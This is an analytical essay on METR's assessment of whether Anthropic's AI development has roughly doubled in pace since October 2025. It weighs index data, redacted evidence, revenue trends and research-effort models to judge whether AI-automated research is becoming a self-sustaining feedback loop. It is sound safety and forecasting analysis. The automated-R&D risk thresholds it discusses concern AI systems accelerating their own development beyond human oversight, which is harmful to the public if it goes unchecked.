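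METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR estimates that the AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

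This estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, so the choice of method matters at least as much as statistical noise. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports METR's suggestion that the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

The result also depends on models that nobody outside Anthropic can test. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given an acceleration of 1.7, and Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express lists three of these models, which finished training between July and October.

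The results for the public models alone could be explained by a single jump at Mythos Preview, followed by progress at the old rate. METR thinks the unreleased models make a lasting increase in the rate more plausible. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits well. Some of the new points may not be independent. Two unreleased models share dates with public ones, which dprkay takes to mean that they are different versions of the same underlying model.

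The AECI covers only tasks that are easy to grade. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR acknowledges messier work may not have accelerated as much. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, which could hide further gains.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80% of the increase in speed. If progress is now twice as fast, it would be 1.2 times as fast without AI, so AI multiplies it by about 1.7. That is well above the 1.15 to 1.3 that Greenblatt had expected for 2026. If progress is actually only 1.3 times as fast, however, AI's factor is 1.23, which is within the forecast range.

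The 80% figure is a judgement based on interviews and internal evidence. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks that other causes unrelated to AI probably mattered in late 2025. Zinner (2026) points out in *Better Models, Better Tools, or a Positive Feedback Loop?* that this does not rule out compute for experiments and for running AI agents as a cause. One Anthropic employee told METR that hiring was probably the main reason for faster progress. The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August, but the company's available compute had also grown a lot.

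The interviews suggest how AI might have helped. One researcher described ideas that people used to skip because each took a day or two to implement, but that now take almost no effort to try. Self-reported productivity gains doubled in a few months to the 12-fold figure mentioned earlier, but METR has long distrusted such self-reports. When it reviewed an earlier risk report, METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

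Kwa (2026) uses the eightfold increase in merged code as separate evidence, and calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Kwa assumes that a line of code is as useful as it was before 2025, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the modelling.

### The redactions

Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it is not confident in this conclusion, and its view changed several times during the work. Nobody outside the two organizations can check the conclusion.

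Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would be commercially damaging and help other developers go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but they apply most strongly to the evidence a modeller needs, such as which research inputs grew. Mowshowitz, who finds the conclusions unsurprising, supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the company.

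METR also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. It also said that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions. The estimate is weaker evidence than an open data set would be, though none of this suggests that it is wrong.

### Set against other evidence from 2026

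Anthropic reported in September that it found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2" in the public version of its August risk report, while in the private version it gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher value plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. When the threshold is exactly two, estimates that differ by only a few percent can lead to opposite headlines.

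The threshold matters because of Anthropic's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Zinner quotes an amended stock-market filing in which Anthropic says it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatic acceleration. Anthropic had not designated any existing model as meeting that definition.

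Epoch AI's index is harder to reconcile with METR's result. The best score on it has risen at a nearly constant 14 points a year since September 2024. METR's line for Anthropic now rises by 29 points a year, according to dprkay, which implies a rate of about 15 before October 2025. If the two indices have comparable scales, Anthropic's score rose by about 15 points more than the public frontier in a year. Part of that difference could be Anthropic catching up, and part could come from unreleased models that Epoch AI has not tested or from Anthropic's choice of benchmarks. The steady frontier line is therefore evidence against a general acceleration up to the summer, but weak evidence about what one company has achieved internally since.

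Revenue growth also seems to have accelerated, but this may be misleading. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* finds that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized rate of 8-fold in 2026. OpenAI has been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold, so total growth speeds up as Anthropic's share rises. For example, if one company starts with 80% of revenue and grows 3.5-fold every year, and another starts with 20% and grows 10-fold, their combined revenue grows 4.8-fold, then 6.2-fold, then 7.9-fold, even though neither company's growth has accelerated.

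### What a doubled pace would mean for Kwa's model

METR's estimate allows a rough test of Kwa's equations, whose parameters predate the assessment. The test uses Kwa's growth rates for January 2026 as the earlier pace and assumes that each AECI point needs the same proportional gain in effective compute. The table shows the labour uplift that AI would have to provide to cause 80% of the acceleration.

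| Pace relative to the earlier one | Labour exponent 0.21 (middle) | Labour exponent 0.35 (maximum) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 4 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 25 | 7 |
| 3 | 87 | 15 |

Kwa's ranges give at most 4.6 for October 2026. If METR's central estimate is right, the model therefore predicts too small an effect from AI, even with the largest exponent Kwa allows. Labour may matter more for algorithms than Kwa assumed, or METR may attribute too much to AI. The test does not refute the model, which is consistent with an acceleration of 1.3, a value METR also considers plausible. But it shows that the labour exponent is the parameter to measure next.

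### Telling a faster pace from a self-sustaining loop

A better research tool can speed up progress without making it self-sustaining. Suppose that λ and β in the Jones equation are both 0.6, that algorithms become three times as efficient every year, and that a new tool doubles research effort once. Progress immediately becomes 52% faster, but the faster work uses up easy ideas sooner. A year later, progress is only 21% faster than before the tool, and it keeps falling toward its old rate. Progress stays at the higher pace only if AI or some other input keeps adding to research effort.

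A pace that stays twice as high would still not be enough, because staff and compute are also growing. One can estimate the loop's strength at Anthropic by combining METR's figures with Cunningham and colleagues' slope of 6.5 points per e-fold and 4.5-fold annual growth in training compute. Algorithms would then be improving about 2.3 times as fast as they would without AI. With λ = 0.6, this requires AI to have multiplied research effort by about 4. Spread over 29 points, that gain in research effort is about 5% per point, a third of the 15% that Cunningham and colleagues' condition requires when the return to research is 1.

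If λ were 0.2, the same acceleration would need 69 times the research effort, and the loop would be almost strong enough to sustain itself. An increase that large is hard to believe when even the staff's own estimates of their productivity gains average 12-fold. A higher return to research could more realistically bring the loop close to self-sustaining, because it would lower the threshold. The estimate is also slightly too low if the newest models have not yet had time to affect research.

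Some feedback clearly exists. Zinner describes how Claude was largely responsible for Anthropic's daily code changes rising from about 2,500 in May to more than 30,000 in September, and then helped the company rebuild its system for storing code. The rebuild removed a bottleneck that Claude had created, but did not directly improve the next model. Researchers also become more productive as they learn to use an existing model, which could look like a feedback loop in the company's overall figures.

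A small experiment that Zinner reports shows how to separate the two. Researchers gave a nine-billion-parameter model extra tools and rules for tasks it had failed, trained it on its successful attempts, and then tested it without them. Its success rate rose from about 40% to 62%, compared with 53% after standard training. The gain that remained without the extra tools and rules is an improvement in the model itself. A laboratory could run an equivalent test by measuring how much each new generation of models adds to research output when the staff, the compute and the tools around the model stay the same. If the gain per ECI point were rising towards the threshold, the loop would be strengthening, and if it were falling, the speed-up would probably fade.

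Modellers can also use the AECI to test the shape of the curve. METR sees no clear evidence of continuous acceleration in the index, though it says that redacted evidence makes such acceleration more plausible. At a steady pace, the index should gain 29 points by October 2027. If the pace keeps multiplying by 1.9 for every 29 points gained, the index should gain about 46 points in that time, on a curve that becomes infinite after 19 months. The two forecasts are only 3 points apart after six months, so an announcement in spring 2027 that progress is on or ahead of trend would do little to distinguish them. By October the gap is 17 points, which will be measurable if Anthropic adds harder benchmarks before the present ones saturate. To tell whether a faster rise was self-sustaining, a modeller would also need the year's growth in research staff and experiment compute, which Anthropic does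 not publish.
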